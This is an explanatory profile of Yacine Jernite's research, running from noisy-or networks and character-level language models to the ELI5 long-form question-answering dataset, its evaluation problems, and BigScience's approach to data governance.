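# Yacine Jernite: from machine learning research at New York University to head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face

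## Who is Yacine Jernite, and what was their doctoral research about?

Yacine Jernite is a machine learning researcher and the head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. They lead a team that works on the social and regulatory context of AI systems. Before that, they spent about eight years on technical research, first at New York University (NYU) and then at Facebook. Most of this research concerned language models, which learn to predict text, usually the next word or character from those before it.

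### Education and career

Jernite studied in France, receiving an engineering diploma from École Polytechnique in August 2011 and a master's degree from the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan in August 2012, according to Jernite's résumé from about 2019. The master's programme, MVA, teaches applied mathematics with a focus on machine learning, machine vision and neuroscience. Jernite also did research at Princeton with David Blei in the early summer of 2011, working on statistical models that sort documents by topic, and in Paris with a team of historians and statisticians from March to August 2012.

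In autumn 2012 Jernite moved to NYU for a doctorate under the computer scientist David Sontag. The thesis, *Learning Representations of Text through Language and Discourse Modeling*, is dated January 2018, though the résumé dates the degree to May 2019. Jernite became a postdoctoral researcher at Facebook AI Research in February 2018 and stayed until 2020, according to the biographies on the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite* and Tech Policy Press' *Yacine Jernite*. The work there included ELI5, a dataset of questions that need paragraph-long answers. Jernite then joined Hugging Face and coordinated data work in BigScience, an international research workshop that trained a multilingual language model.

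### Hidden causes, emergency patients and a medieval church

Jernite's first papers used probabilistic graphical models and had little to do with language. These models represent uncertain quantities as points in a network, with a line joining two points when one depends directly on the other.

One such network, the noisy-or model, suits medical diagnosis. Its top layer holds unobserved causes (diseases) and its bottom layer holds observed effects (symptoms), each either present or absent. Each disease that is present has an independent chance of producing the symptom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu triggers a cough with probability 0.8, pneumonia with probability 0.6, and causes outside the model with probability 0.1. A patient with both illnesses has no cough only if all three fail to trigger one, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072, so the chance of a cough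 is 92.8%. With flu alone, it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, or 82%. The model needs only one number for each link between a disease and a symptom.

The calculation is easy to run forwards but hard to run backwards, from symptom records to diseases, when the number of diseases and their links to symptoms are unknown. *Unsupervised Learning of Noisy-Or Bayesian Networks* (2013) solved a simpler version of this problem, in which the links are known and only their strengths are missing. It also identified an obstacle to solving the harder version, which is that statistics on three symptoms at a time are not enough to determine the number of hidden causes.

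In *Discovering Hidden Variables in Noisy-Or Networks using Quartet Tests*, from December 2013, Jernite, Yoni Halpern and Sontag moved up to groups of four symptoms. Their method needs each hidden cause to have a "quartet", four symptoms that share that cause and no other. It arranges the probabilities of the sixteen possible combinations of four symptoms in a four-by-four table, with the first two symptoms along the rows and the other two along the columns. If a single yes-or-no cause links the four, the table is the sum of two simple patterns, one for when the cause is present and one for when it is absent. The table then has a rank of at most two, which can be checked from its eigenvalues. Once the algorithm has found a cause, it subtracts that cause's influence from the data, which can expose quartets that the cause had been hiding. Jernite and his colleagues proved that the amount of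 data required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The proof depends on the network having the right structure, which real diseases don't always fit. The model assumes hidden causes are independent of one another, but diabetes raises the risk of hypertension, as noted in the earlier noisy-or paper.

From September 2013 to May 2016, Jernite also collaborated occasionally with Dr Horng and the medical informatics team in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They aimed to improve how staff enter information into the electronic medical record. Jernite's own publication list includes a 2013 workshop paper on predicting a patient's chief complaint (the short statement of why they have come) at triage. Sontag's lab, on its page *Yacine Jernite*, lists later papers from the same line of work on an autocomplete tool for recording presenting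 problems and an automated trigger that supports decisions about sepsis.

The Paris stay led to *The random subgraph model for the analysis of an ecclesiastical network* (2012), which the *Annals of Applied Statistics* published in 2014. The paper studies a network of relations in the church of Merovingian Gaul. Historians already knew one way to divide the network into parts, and the statisticians wanted to find a second, hidden grouping of people by their pattern of relations. In their model, the same hidden groups can appear in every part but in different proportions, so historians can compare the parts. The statisticians estimated the groups with an approximate inference procedure and used a separate criterion to choose how many there were.

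### The thesis: machines for "mass reading"

Jernite opens the thesis with the history of publishing. The printing press, the steam press and the internet each made texts cheaper to produce and spread, until the cost fell to almost nothing and the difficulty shifted to readers. A medical researcher may find a dozen articles that answer one question differently, and a citizen has to weigh newspapers against social media posts. Search engines help readers find documents, but readers still have to compare and combine what the documents say. Jernite proposes "mass reading", in which systems consider all this text on people's behalf. Such a system needs an internal representation of what a text means, and the thesis addresses two questions involved in building one: what unit of text a model should read in, and what task it should train on.

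A corpus is a collection of text for training or testing a model. A training objective is the score that training is meant to improve. For a standard language model, the objective is the probability the model gives to the corpus, which is the probability of the first word, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Perplexity is a measure of error based on this probability. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in a hundred would have a perplexity of 100, as if it were guessing among a hundred equally likely words each time.

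### Words or characters?

Most language models of the period stored a separate list of numbers, an embedding, for every word in the vocabulary. Nothing in this design links related words such as "eventful" and "uneventfully", and the models learn rare words badly because those words seldom appear in the training text. The thesis presents two remedies.

The first is a model that still predicts whole words but builds its representation of each incoming word from the spelling. It turns every character into a list of 15 numbers and places these lists side by side. Filters one to seven characters wide slide along the word, each responding to some pattern of letters, and the model keeps only each filter's strongest response. The large version has 1,100 filters, so a word becomes 1,100 numbers. These pass through a "highway" layer, which mixes some of the numbers together and lets others through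 unchanged. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then processes the sentence word by word, keeps a running summary of it, and predicts the next word.

On the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus of about a million words, the results were as follows.

| Model | Perplexity | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word input, small | 97.6 | 5 million |
| Character input, small | 92.3 | 5 million |
| Word input, large | 85.4 | 20 million |
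| Character input, large | 78.9 | 19 million |
| Best earlier word-based LSTM | 78.4 | 52 million |

The large character model came within half a point of the best earlier system with about 60% fewer parameters. The gains were larger in languages with more word endings. The large model's perplexity fell from 493 to 371 in Czech and from 357 to 261 in Russian. A competing model that first split words into stems and endings came closer, and on Arabic the large versions of the two models tied at 148.

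The highway layer mattered a good deal, and without it the large model's perplexity rose to 84.6. The nearest neighbours of "you" were similarly spelled words such as "your" and "youth" before the layer, but the nearest was "we" after it. Contrary to expectation, the filters did not in general pick out real prefixes and stems. The advantage over word input shrank with more training text. In German, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it fell from 17% on a million words to 9% on 25 million.

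This is the best-known paper behind the thesis, and Jernite specifies who did what. Yoon Kim did the work as a master's student supervised by Jernite and Sontag. The three developed the model and method together. Kim wrote the code and most of the paper, with help from Alexander Rush, Jernite and Sontag.

The second remedy is to process text one character at a time instead of one word at a time. This is slow, and much of the computation is wasted because some letters, such as those after "the prime min", are easy to predict. Jernite worked on this problem during an internship at Facebook, with Edouard Grave, Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov. They started from a recurrent network, which holds a list of numbers (its state) and updates all of it after each character. They added a small scheduler that computes a fraction between 0 and 1 from the current state and the new character, and the network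 updates only that fraction of its state. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of entries updated, so updating 300 entries out of 1,000 takes 9% of the multiplications needed for a full update.

Without intervention, the network learned to update everything at every step. The team therefore added a penalty that pushed the fraction updated towards a target. They also started with a gradual boundary between the updated and unchanged parts and made it sharper as training went on.

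The models were scored in bits per character, a measure closely related to perplexity. On the Penn Treebank, a plain network with 1,024 entries scored 1.47, while the variable network scored 1.46 with as much computation as a 760-entry network. A more elaborate variable network matched its full-computation counterpart at 1.42 with less than half the operations. On Text8, a larger corpus of 100 million characters, the variable models were somewhat less accurate, with the best scoring 1.63 against 1.58 for the full-computation model.

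The scheduler learned to increase activity at the ends of words, and sometimes between parts of a word, as in "long-stand-ing". When the network read text as raw bits, with eight bits to a character, activity rose about every eight bits. It learned both patterns without being given the boundaries. Jernite warns that fewer operations do not automatically mean less time on ordinary graphics processors.

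ELMo, an influential 2018 model, also built its word inputs from characters, using filters and highway layers. But byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often, became the dominant method. In the thesis, Jernite describes it as needing little computation and "somewhat crude." Most large language models since have processed text in word pieces of this kind. Variable computation remained a research topic, and the standard transformer, the design behind most of those models, does the same amount of computation for every piece.

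### What should a model learn to do?

Jernite argues that predicting words is a good general exercise because it draws on many abilities. In their example, a person wants to keep files secure, sees a wooden box and a safe on a table, and does not know how to open the ____. Predicting the missing word takes grammar, because it must be a noun, and memory, because it is probably one of the objects just mentioned. Choosing "safe" over "box" also takes some knowledge of safes. Jernite calls language modeling a "first shot" at an objective for learning language in general. In the second half of the thesis, they try to reduce the computation it requires, then to change the objective, and finally to find another to use alongside it.

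**A learned tree of words.** To predict one word, an ordinary model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. A tree places each word at the end of a path, so the model only has to choose a branch at each fork. With 65 branches at each fork, a model can reach any of 274,625 words in three choices, computing only 195 scores. But a bad tree makes those choices hard, and the best tree depends on word representations that are still changing during training.

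With Anna Choromanska and Sontag, Jernite found a way to learn both together. Each fork gets a score:

J = (2/M) Σᵢ qᵢ Σⱼ |pⱼ − pⱼ|ᵢ|

Here M is the number of branches, qᵢ is the share of the examples at this fork that belong to word i, pⱼ is the overall probability of taking branch j, and pⱼ|ᵢ is that probability for word i alone. In another invented example, a fork has two branches and two equally common words. If "pie" goes left 90% of the time and "was" 10%, the overall probability of going left is 0.5, pⱼ and pⱼ|ᵢ always differ by 0.4, and J is 0.8. If each word always took its own branch, J would reach its maximum of 1. If both words went left half the time, J would be 0. A high score means that the fork separates words cleanly and splits the examples evenly. The algorithm regularly rebuilds the tree from the top, sending each word down the branch that raises J most, and trains the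 rest of the model as usual between rebuilds.

The test was a corpus of novels with 50 million words and a vocabulary of 250,000.

| Method | Perplexity | Training, ms per batch | Prediction, ms per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every word | 149 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| Learned tree | 148 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Random tree | 160 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Tree from clusters of similar words | 212 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

So the learned tree predicted about seven times as fast with no loss of quality. Surprisingly, grouping similar words did worse than grouping them at random, as the last row shows. Jernite guesses that this is because grouping similar words leaves the hardest distinctions to the deepest forks. A second test, predicting tags for Flickr photographs from their captions, suggests that the learned tree's advantage shrinks as representations grow. With small representations, it scored 32.1%, against 29.9% for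 an equally wide tree based on word frequency. With representations four times the size, the scores were 36.6% and 36.4%.

The theory also has a gap, which Jernite points out. The main theorem, whose original proof Choromanska wrote, bounds the error if every fork reaches some minimum score, but nothing guarantees that the algorithm gets every fork there. The method later became less necessary. Word pieces kept vocabularies manageable, and faster processors made it practical to score every entry, as most later models do.

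A model that reads from left to right predicts each word without seeing what follows. In the example of the safe, it is also rewarded very little for the one choice that requires understanding. In earlier work with Rush and Sontag, from 2015, Jernite tried a Markov random field, which scores an entire text by adding up a number for every pair of nearby words. Turning that score into a probability requires dividing by the total over all possible texts of the same length, which is infeasible to compute directly for a corpus of a million words.

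To get around this, they joined the end of the corpus to its beginning. All positions on the resulting circle are equivalent, so a calculation for one serves for all. Together with an approximation that can only underestimate the probability, this made the amount of computation in each training step independent of the length of the corpus. The computation still grew with the square of the vocabulary size, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million pairs.

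Training on the Penn Treebank took three hours, while a more conventional method had not finished after 48. On labelling parts of speech, the model scored 96.0% against 95.8% for a standard tagger, and 76.0% against 65.4% on words absent from its training data. Jernite attributes the larger gap to the model's use of features such as capital letters and word endings, so it is weak evidence for the approach of scoring whole texts. Later large language models kept the left-to-right method.

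Jernite then worked with Samuel Bowman and Sontag on three training objectives meant to reward a model for understanding how sentences fit together, without human labels and with less computation than predicting every word.

- ORDER shows the model two neighbouring sentences, swapped half the time, and asks whether they have been swapped.
- NEXT gives the first three sentences of a paragraph and five later ones, and asks which comes fourth.
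- CONJUNCTION removes an opening such as "however" or "in fact" from the second of two sentences and asks which of nine kinds of link it expressed.

Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books supplied 104 million examples for ORDER, 5.4 million for NEXT and 1.6 million for CONJUNCTION. After 24 hours of training on all three, the best type of network got 60.9% right on ORDER (guessing gives 50%), 35.6% on NEXT (guessing gives 20%) and 39.1% on CONJUNCTION.

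Jernite tested whether the resulting sentence representations were useful elsewhere on a collection of standard tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Combined with a plain sum of ready-made word embeddings, they averaged 0.817. Skip-Thought, an earlier method that learns by generating the neighbouring sentences, averaged 0.800 with the same addition after five days of training. InferSent, which learned from human-labelled examples, did better than both at 0.845. Much of the new method's performance depended on the added word embeddings. On their own, the new representations averaged 0.775, slightly below the 0.787 of the word embeddings alone. CONJUNCTION was the most useful single exercise, reaching 0.814 with the embeddings, close to the full method's 0.817.

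Jernite did most of the coding and writing for this project and for the ones on the tree and the random field. Haoyue Shi helped with the sentence experiments, and Rush helped with the random field experiments. Sontag had a large part in writing and editing all the papers except the one from the Facebook internship.

Exercises of this type were briefly popular. Google's BERT (2018) learned partly by judging whether one passage followed another, and ALBERT (2019) by spotting swapped passages, a task very close to ORDER. RoBERTa (2019) dropped BERT's exercise and performed no worse. Since then, large generative models have gone back to predicting the next piece of text as their main training, followed by training on instructions and human preferences.

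Jernite ends the thesis with a sketch, borrowed from philosophy, of what "meaning" might be. It starts with the set of all the ways the world could be. Reading a sentence rules some of them out, and the sentence's meaning is the change it makes to the set. A good summary is then a short text that leaves a reader with nearly the same set of possible worlds as the long one. Jernite ran no experiments on the idea and left open its hardest part, which is deciding which worlds belong in the set before reading begins.

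## What did Jernite do at Facebook AI Research, and what did the ELI5 dataset show?

Jernite returned to Facebook as a postdoctoral researcher in 2018. The papers from this period on Jernite's own publication list all date from May to August 2019, and most deal with how to train a language system from few suitable examples.

CraftAssist was an assistant that followed typed English commands in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Jernite is third of nine authors on the framework paper, *CraftAssist* (2019), which came with code, training data and 2,586 player-built houses. He is first author of *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (Jernite, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), which covers the parser, the part that interprets commands. The parser turned a sentence such as "Make three oak wood houses to the left of the dark grey church" into a tree of fields for the action, the object,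 the material, the number and the place. The team wrote 3,900 templates that generate commands along with their trees, and had crowd workers reword 32,000 of the generated commands. The best parser got about 81% of the reworded commands entirely right. Accuracy was lower on commands that people thought up themselves, at best 46.5% for players typing to a bot during a game and 19.6% for people who only imagined doing so. The grammar could express 86% of the imagined commands, so most of the failures on them came from the parser rather than the grammar.

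Jernite wrote the summarization paper alone. In *Unsupervised Text Summarization via Mixed Model Back-Translation*, Jernite (2019) trained a system to shorten the opening of a news story into a headline without showing it any story paired with its own headline. The method starts with a crude summarizer, for example one that keeps the words most likely to appear in headlines. Its output, paired with the real stories, trains a second model to expand headlines into stories. That model expands real headlines into artificial stories, and these pairs train a better summarizer. The expansion models could stray badly from the headline, and one that was given a headline about the partial privatization of the power company EDF wrote about Gaz de France and nuclear plants. Still, pooling the artificial stories from three different crude summarizers worked better than using any one of them.

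The results are ROUGE scores, which measure how much a machine's text shares words and phrases with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "jellyfish have no brain", then "jellyfish have no bones" matches three of the four words and gets a ROUGE-1 of 75, even though it means something different. Jernite's system reached a ROUGE-1 of 30.2, compared with 28.1 for the best earlier system without paired examples and 35.3 for one trained on 3.8 million pairs. Large language models now summarize on request, so few people need the method for English news.

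### Building ELI5

ELI5 was a way to train and test something close to the "mass reading" that Jernite had proposed in the thesis. The name comes from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Angela Fan is the paper's first author, and Jernite and Ethan Perez share equal credit. The task is long-form question answering, which means answering open questions with a paragraph or more. Answers in ELI5 average 131 words, compared with 14 in MS MARCO, which has the next longest answers among the datasets the team examined.

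For *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected posts up to July 2018. They kept questions that had at least two more upvotes than downvotes and at least one answer that met the same threshold. This left 272,000 questions, each with its highest-voted answer as the reference. One question was how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The 327-word answer begins with the correction that jellyfish do have a rough nervous system.

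To give the models source material, the team searched a July 2018 copy of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, and took the 100 most relevant pages for each question, excluding Reddit. These pages averaged 212,000 words per question, far too many for most models of the time, so the team split them into sentences and scored each sentence by TF-IDF. This method counts the words a sentence shares with the question and gives rare words more weight, so "jellyfish" counts for much more than "without". The team kept 15 passages, each a high-scoring sentence with one sentence of context on either side, and joined them into a single document. The jellyfish document has 1,070 words and mentions primitive nerve cells that sense light and touch.

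The team also read 500 random examples and found that 94.5% of the human answers were correct and 65% of the documents contained the full answer. To stop models from scoring well by remembering a nearly identical question, they drew the 10,000 validation and 25,000 test questions only from those with no close TF-IDF match elsewhere in the dataset. This left 237,000 questions for training.

### What the models wrote

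An extractive system copies sentences from its sources, and an abstractive one writes new sentences. The best extractive model, BidAF, returned the five sentences it scored highest. Its jellyfish answer opens "But none of these hypotheses make much sense for a jellyfish", without including the hypotheses, and then gives a decent account of the ring of neurons around the animal's bell. A plain language model contradicted itself ("They can not move. They move.") and kept repeating itself about nerves and muscles.

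The strongest abstractive model was trained on several tasks besides answering questions, such as filling in missing words and generating the document from the question. Its answers stayed on topic and read more smoothly than the language model's, but it also wrote that jellyfish have "a bunch of nervous systems that act like a filter".

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the most similar training question | 16.7 | 12.5 |
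| Extractive, by TF-IDF | 20.6 | 17.0 |
| Extractive, BidAF | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Abstractive, question only | 28.3 | 22.7 |
| Abstractive, question and document | 28.3 | 22.8 |
| Abstractive, multi-task | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| Extractive upper bound, 15 passages | 27.4 | 19.9 |
| Extractive upper bound, all 100 pages | 54.8 | 40.3 |

The multi-task model had the highest ROUGE score of any real system, though Fan and colleagues cautioned that ROUGE on full answers cannot rank an abstractive system against an extractive one. When they checked a small sample against the documents, they judged 40% of the extractive answers accurate and only 19% of the multi-task answers fully accurate. The multi-task answers were more often relevant, at 84% against 68%. Crowd workers, who had no documents to check against, slightly preferred the multi-task answers, choosing them over the extractive ones in 57% of comparisons.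 The workers chose human answers over any model's at least 85.5% of the time.

For the two upper bounds, a program picked up to ten sentences that overlapped most with the reference answer. It scored 27.4 with the 15 passages and 54.8 with all 100 pages, so the selection step was discarding a lot of text that resembled good answers. In a follow-up on 1,000 questions, the team kept 500 passages per question. Fewer than 9% of the sentences the program picked came from the 20 highest-ranked passages, because word overlap with a question is a poor guide to where its answer lies.

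But part of the gap must be chance, because a program that already has the answer will find more matching words in 212,000 words than in 858, even if the extra sentences explain nothing. The team found a full answer in 65% of the short documents it read, which suggests that retrieval was a smaller obstacle than the two scores imply. The standard abstractive model also did no better on ROUGE-1 with the document than without it, so better retrieval alone might not have helped much.

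### The 2020 demonstration

After moving to Hugging Face, Jernite published a working system that anyone could try online. It drew on Wikipedia, split into 100-word passages. Nobody had marked which passages answered which ELI5 questions, so Jernite used the Reddit answers as stand-ins for the passages, since the two are similar in style.

The retriever turns each question and each answer into 128 numbers. It trains on batches of 512 question-and-answer pairs, and has to pick out each question's own answer from the batch. For question qᵢ, the probability it gives to the right answer aᵢ is

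p(aᵢ | qᵢ) = exp(qᵢ · aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · aⱼ)

where the dot product qᵢ · aᵢ is large when the two lists of numbers point the same way, and the sum runs over all the answers in the batch. Once trained, the retriever treats Wikipedia passages as if they were answers and returns the ten best matches. BART, a text generator already trained on a large corpus, then reads the question and the passages and writes a reply.

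The new retriever took less than a third as long as a standard word-matching search but was barely more thorough: its passages contained 32.5% of the words in the human answers, with rare words weighted more heavily, compared with 32.1% for the word-matching search. The written answers were uneven. The system correctly explained that room-temperature water feels colder than air because water conducts heat better, but when asked about studded leather in post-apocalyptic films, it credited Alfred Hitchcock. The demonstration's code, copied in GitLink's *eli5 app*, includes a warning against using the answers for practical purposes. The app also displayed the Wikipedia passages and the most similar question in the training data, so users could see where an answer might have come from.

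### Overlap and the trouble with ROUGE

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) scaled up Jernite's retriever training method, using batches of 12,288 instead of 512, and added a larger text generator. Their system topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, but they then showed that this ranking meant little.

First, Krishna and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L hardly changed, falling from 24.4 to 24.2. People comparing the answers preferred those generated with the real passages 40% of the time and those generated with random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. When the generator was set to vary its word choices more, people slightly preferred the answers generated with random passages. The researchers also tried Jernite's demonstration and found no evidence that it used its passages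 either.

One reason may be that the model had seen the questions before. Krishna and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare 300 validation questions with similar training questions, and at least 81% had a paraphrase in the training data. The questions came from the version of ELI5 in KILT, a benchmark for systems that retrieve documents, so the exact figure may not hold for the original test set. Agreement between the workers was only fair, and an automatic classifier found paraphrases for only 43.6% of questions. Either figure is far too high for a test meant to use new questions.

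Fan and colleagues had checked for this problem in an appendix. They grouped validation questions by their TF-IDF similarity to the training questions and found that similarity had very little effect on ROUGE. But they had already used TF-IDF to filter the questions, and it misses paraphrases that use different words. For example, "Why is the sky blue?" and "What gives the daytime atmosphere its colour?" have almost no TF-IDF similarity.

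Krishna and colleagues' own scores partly agree with the appendix, since questions with a paraphrase got a ROUGE-L of 24.3 and those without got 24.8. This would be more reassuring if ROUGE-L measured the quality of answers. On the KILT validation questions, they compared real systems with some that made no attempt to answer:

| Text submitted as the answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
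| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an earlier retrieval system | 16.1 |
| BART with a trained retriever | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |

Repeating the question scored higher on ROUGE-L than two real systems did, and the new system scored higher than the human answers. Yet people preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the new system's answer 14% of the time. ROUGE-L scores also depend on the software used to compute them. The answers from Jernite's demonstration scored 14.9 with one implementation and 25.8 with another that processed the text differently.

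Krishna and colleagues recommended testing every system with random passages, and keeping whole subjects out of the training data to prevent overlap. They still thought human evaluation was necessary, but it was hard to do well. Their volunteers, mostly computer science students, needed about two minutes per pair of answers and often didn't know enough about the subject to spot errors.

### Can researchers still get the data?

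The ELI5 dataset is no longer available from Hugging Face. The copy there relied on Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit posts. Reddit announced new restrictions and paid access on April 18, 2023, and banned Pushshift on May 1, according to Archive Team, a group that preserves websites. Jernite co-wrote a notice about the missing source data, and Hugging Face's data card, *ELI5*, now describes the dataset as defunct.

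Archive Team points to another copy, a downloadable archive of Reddit posts from 2005 to 2022, which covers the whole period of ELI5. Li, Chang and colleagues still used 11,500 ELI5 questions in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), two years after the restrictions. According to the data card, the licensing status is uncertain, and the creators removed user IDs but did not otherwise anonymize the posts. Reddit has since begun selling access and signed licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Reddit says AI companies misused the Wayback Machine to scrape its content*.

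### Judging long answers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use another language model to grade the answers. By this measure, the models of 2019 are far behind newer ones. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to score answers out of five, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, scored at least four on 97% of its ELI5 answers.

They also tested the effect of training a model to raise a particular score. Before this training, a small Qwen model scored four or more on 66% of ELI5 questions. Training it to raise ROUGE-L cut this to 51%, while training it with a small scoring model that had learned from rated answers raised it to 85%. A larger scoring model raised it to 92% but also made the answers wordier, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was rewarding length. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of AI judges, along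 with preferences for neat formatting and for answers from their own model family.

These judges do better on a narrower task. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a model checked individual facts within long answers and was right 94% of the time.

ROUGE is still in use, and its scores partly reflect whether an answer fits the question. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) compared five small models' answers to Reddit questions with the replies people had posted. ROUGE-L ranged from 16.7 to 21.8 for real answers and from 11.7 to 12.8 for answers shuffled between questions. Neither ROUGE nor the newer measures could both distinguish real answers from shuffled ones and reliably rank the models. Krishnappa and colleagues attribute this to the measures, but three AI judges also found little difference between the models,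 which may have been about equally good.

Longer texts are harder to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with experts on reports, surveys and stories averaging about 9,000 tokens (word pieces). Without extra guidance, GPT-4o-mini matched the experts 39% of the time and GLM-5.1 61%. Written grading criteria did not reliably improve agreement. They raised GPT-5.2's agreement with experts on the structure of scientific surveys from 42% to 72%, but lowered it on the surveys' content from 33% to 20%.

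## What did Jernite do in BigScience, and how was its data to be governed?

Jernite moved from Facebook to Hugging Face in 2020. The company's biography of Jernite describes them as a co-organizer and data area chair of BigScience, the research workshop that began in January 2021. Their published biographies don't include their first job title at Hugging Face.

### The workshop and its model

BigScience grew out of conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. The machine had close to 2,700 graphics processors, enough to train a language model with around 100 billion parameters. According to Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, the organizers wanted to train such a model openly because companies were training most models of that size privately, without oversight from the people the models were most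 likely to harm.

The organizers launched the workshop publicly in May 2021 and held its last event on May 27, 2022. Ten proposed working groups grew to 30, covering subjects from model design to law and carbon emissions. In early July 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it under a licence that set conditions on its use. It was one of the largest multilingual models of its time, though newer open-weight models have since overtaken it.

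BigScience described itself as having more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries. About 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could identify only 365 who contributed directly to the released work. They mapped 308 of these contributors to 38 countries of residence.

Jernite and other organizers co-wrote this account, so it is an insiders' view. The survey at the end drew only 24 replies, mostly favourable. Respondents rated communication within their groups highly and communication between groups much lower, and some objected to the dominance of English.

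### Jernite's share of the work

Jernite chaired the area of dataset creation. A BigScience planning document divides the area into groups for governance, software tools and finding sources, with further groups on law and privacy. Jernite also co-chaired the governance group with Margaret Mitchell and Huu Nguyen, and belonged to the group that organized the workshop.

Chairs coordinated the volunteers and ran decision-making. If nobody else was active, they had to do a minimal version of the task themselves. For the data groups, this meant gathering text from Common Crawl, the web archive that the ELI5 team had also used.

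This work produced a corpus called ROOTS. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) lists what each person did. Jernite defined the project's main goals, advised on collecting and filtering the data, contributed tools for finding sources and some early cleaning scripts, and helped write the paper. Others did most of the building. For example, Albert Villanova del Moral led the gathering of sources, and Hugo Laurençon wrote the filtering software for the web crawl.

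### Whose text, and under whose law?

Data governance is the rules, roles and agreements that determine who may collect, hold, use and remove data. ELI5 took its questions and answers from one English-language forum, but BLOOM needed text from many countries. A single document could involve its author, the people it mentions and the company that publishes it.

The law also differs from place to place. In the United States, a developer may be able to rely on fair use, which permits some socially beneficial uses of copyrighted work, but not every country has this principle. Japan and the European Union have their own copyright exceptions for research that analyses large amounts of text. European data protection law can also give people rights over personal information they published themselves.

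In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022), Jernite, Rogers and colleagues examined how researchers already managed datasets. Organizations such as the Linguistic Data Consortium keep datasets stable and easy to find, but they give the people represented in the data little say. Public repositories leave uploaders to work out whether sharing is legal, which many lack the expertise to do. Jernite and colleagues concluded that such repositories could not provide the oversight they wanted. Hugging Face, Jernite's employer, runs one of these repositories as a central part of its business, so the criticism applied to it too.

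The closest existing model was Wikimedia, the family of projects that includes Wikipedia. Its volunteers write and revise their own rules and build many of the tools needed to apply them. But its open licences can conflict with the wishes of Indigenous communities who worry that outsiders will exploit their knowledge.

The governance group started with about ten people. They went through BigScience's planning documents, marked the values that the writers had stated or implied, and argued over definitions in meetings. They arrived at eight:

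| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Everyone can use cultural resources and language technology without prejudice |
| Autonomy, consent and contestation | People and communities control whether public resources include their language data |
| Privacy | People control who can see information that identifies them |
| Just rewards | People share in the financial and social benefits of their language and data |
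| Licensing and attribution | People have legal control over their data and their work |
| Local knowledge | Local understanding takes priority in local decisions |
| Participation | The people involved can change these values and definitions |
| Beneficence | Do no harm |

Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia pressed for a fair division of benefits and pointed out that fully open data can make exploitation easier. The group also looked to human rights texts for support but found them insufficient, because these documents mostly concern individuals and states, while companies and communities also create and manage language data. This is one reason for the emphasis on local knowledge and participation.

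### Six roles and a radio archive

Jernite and colleagues proposed a permanent international network with six kinds of participant. Suppose a radio archive in Dakar holds transcripts of Wolof phone-in programmes, and a laboratory in Paris wants to train a language model on them.

| Participant | Job | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights-holders | Decide whether to share their data | The radio station, and callers whose personal details appear |
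| Data providers | Bring data into the network | The archive |
| Data hosts | Store the data and control access | A university library in Dakar |
| Data modelers | Request data to study or to train models | The laboratory in Paris |
| Data helpers | Advise on the law and speak for affected people | Senegalese lawyers and a privacy group |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Brings the others together and supplies standard contracts and tools | An international body with representatives of all the other roles |

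The archive agrees to share the transcripts for research only. The library accepts this condition and adds that nobody may pass on copies. The library's contract with the laboratory must then include both restrictions. This is called flow-down, because each party passes the restrictions it received, along with any it adds, to the next.

Flow-down gets complicated when a host combines text from many providers, each with its own licence. The Data Stewardship Organization would therefore keep a classification of licences to help hosts work out which restrictions apply to a combined dataset. It would also offer a standard licence to providers who could not afford to write one, though providers could still use their own terms.

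Suppose a caller who talked about an illness on air asks the library to remove the conversation. The library decides whether the request is legitimate. Since the caller and the library are in the same country, they are likely to be subject to the same law and have a similar idea of what is private. This is partly why Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts around the world.

The library deletes the conversation from its copy. The laboratory still has the old version, but its contract can require it to fetch the current one at fixed intervals. If the interval is six months and the library deletes the conversation just after the laboratory's March update, the laboratory may keep using the old version until September.

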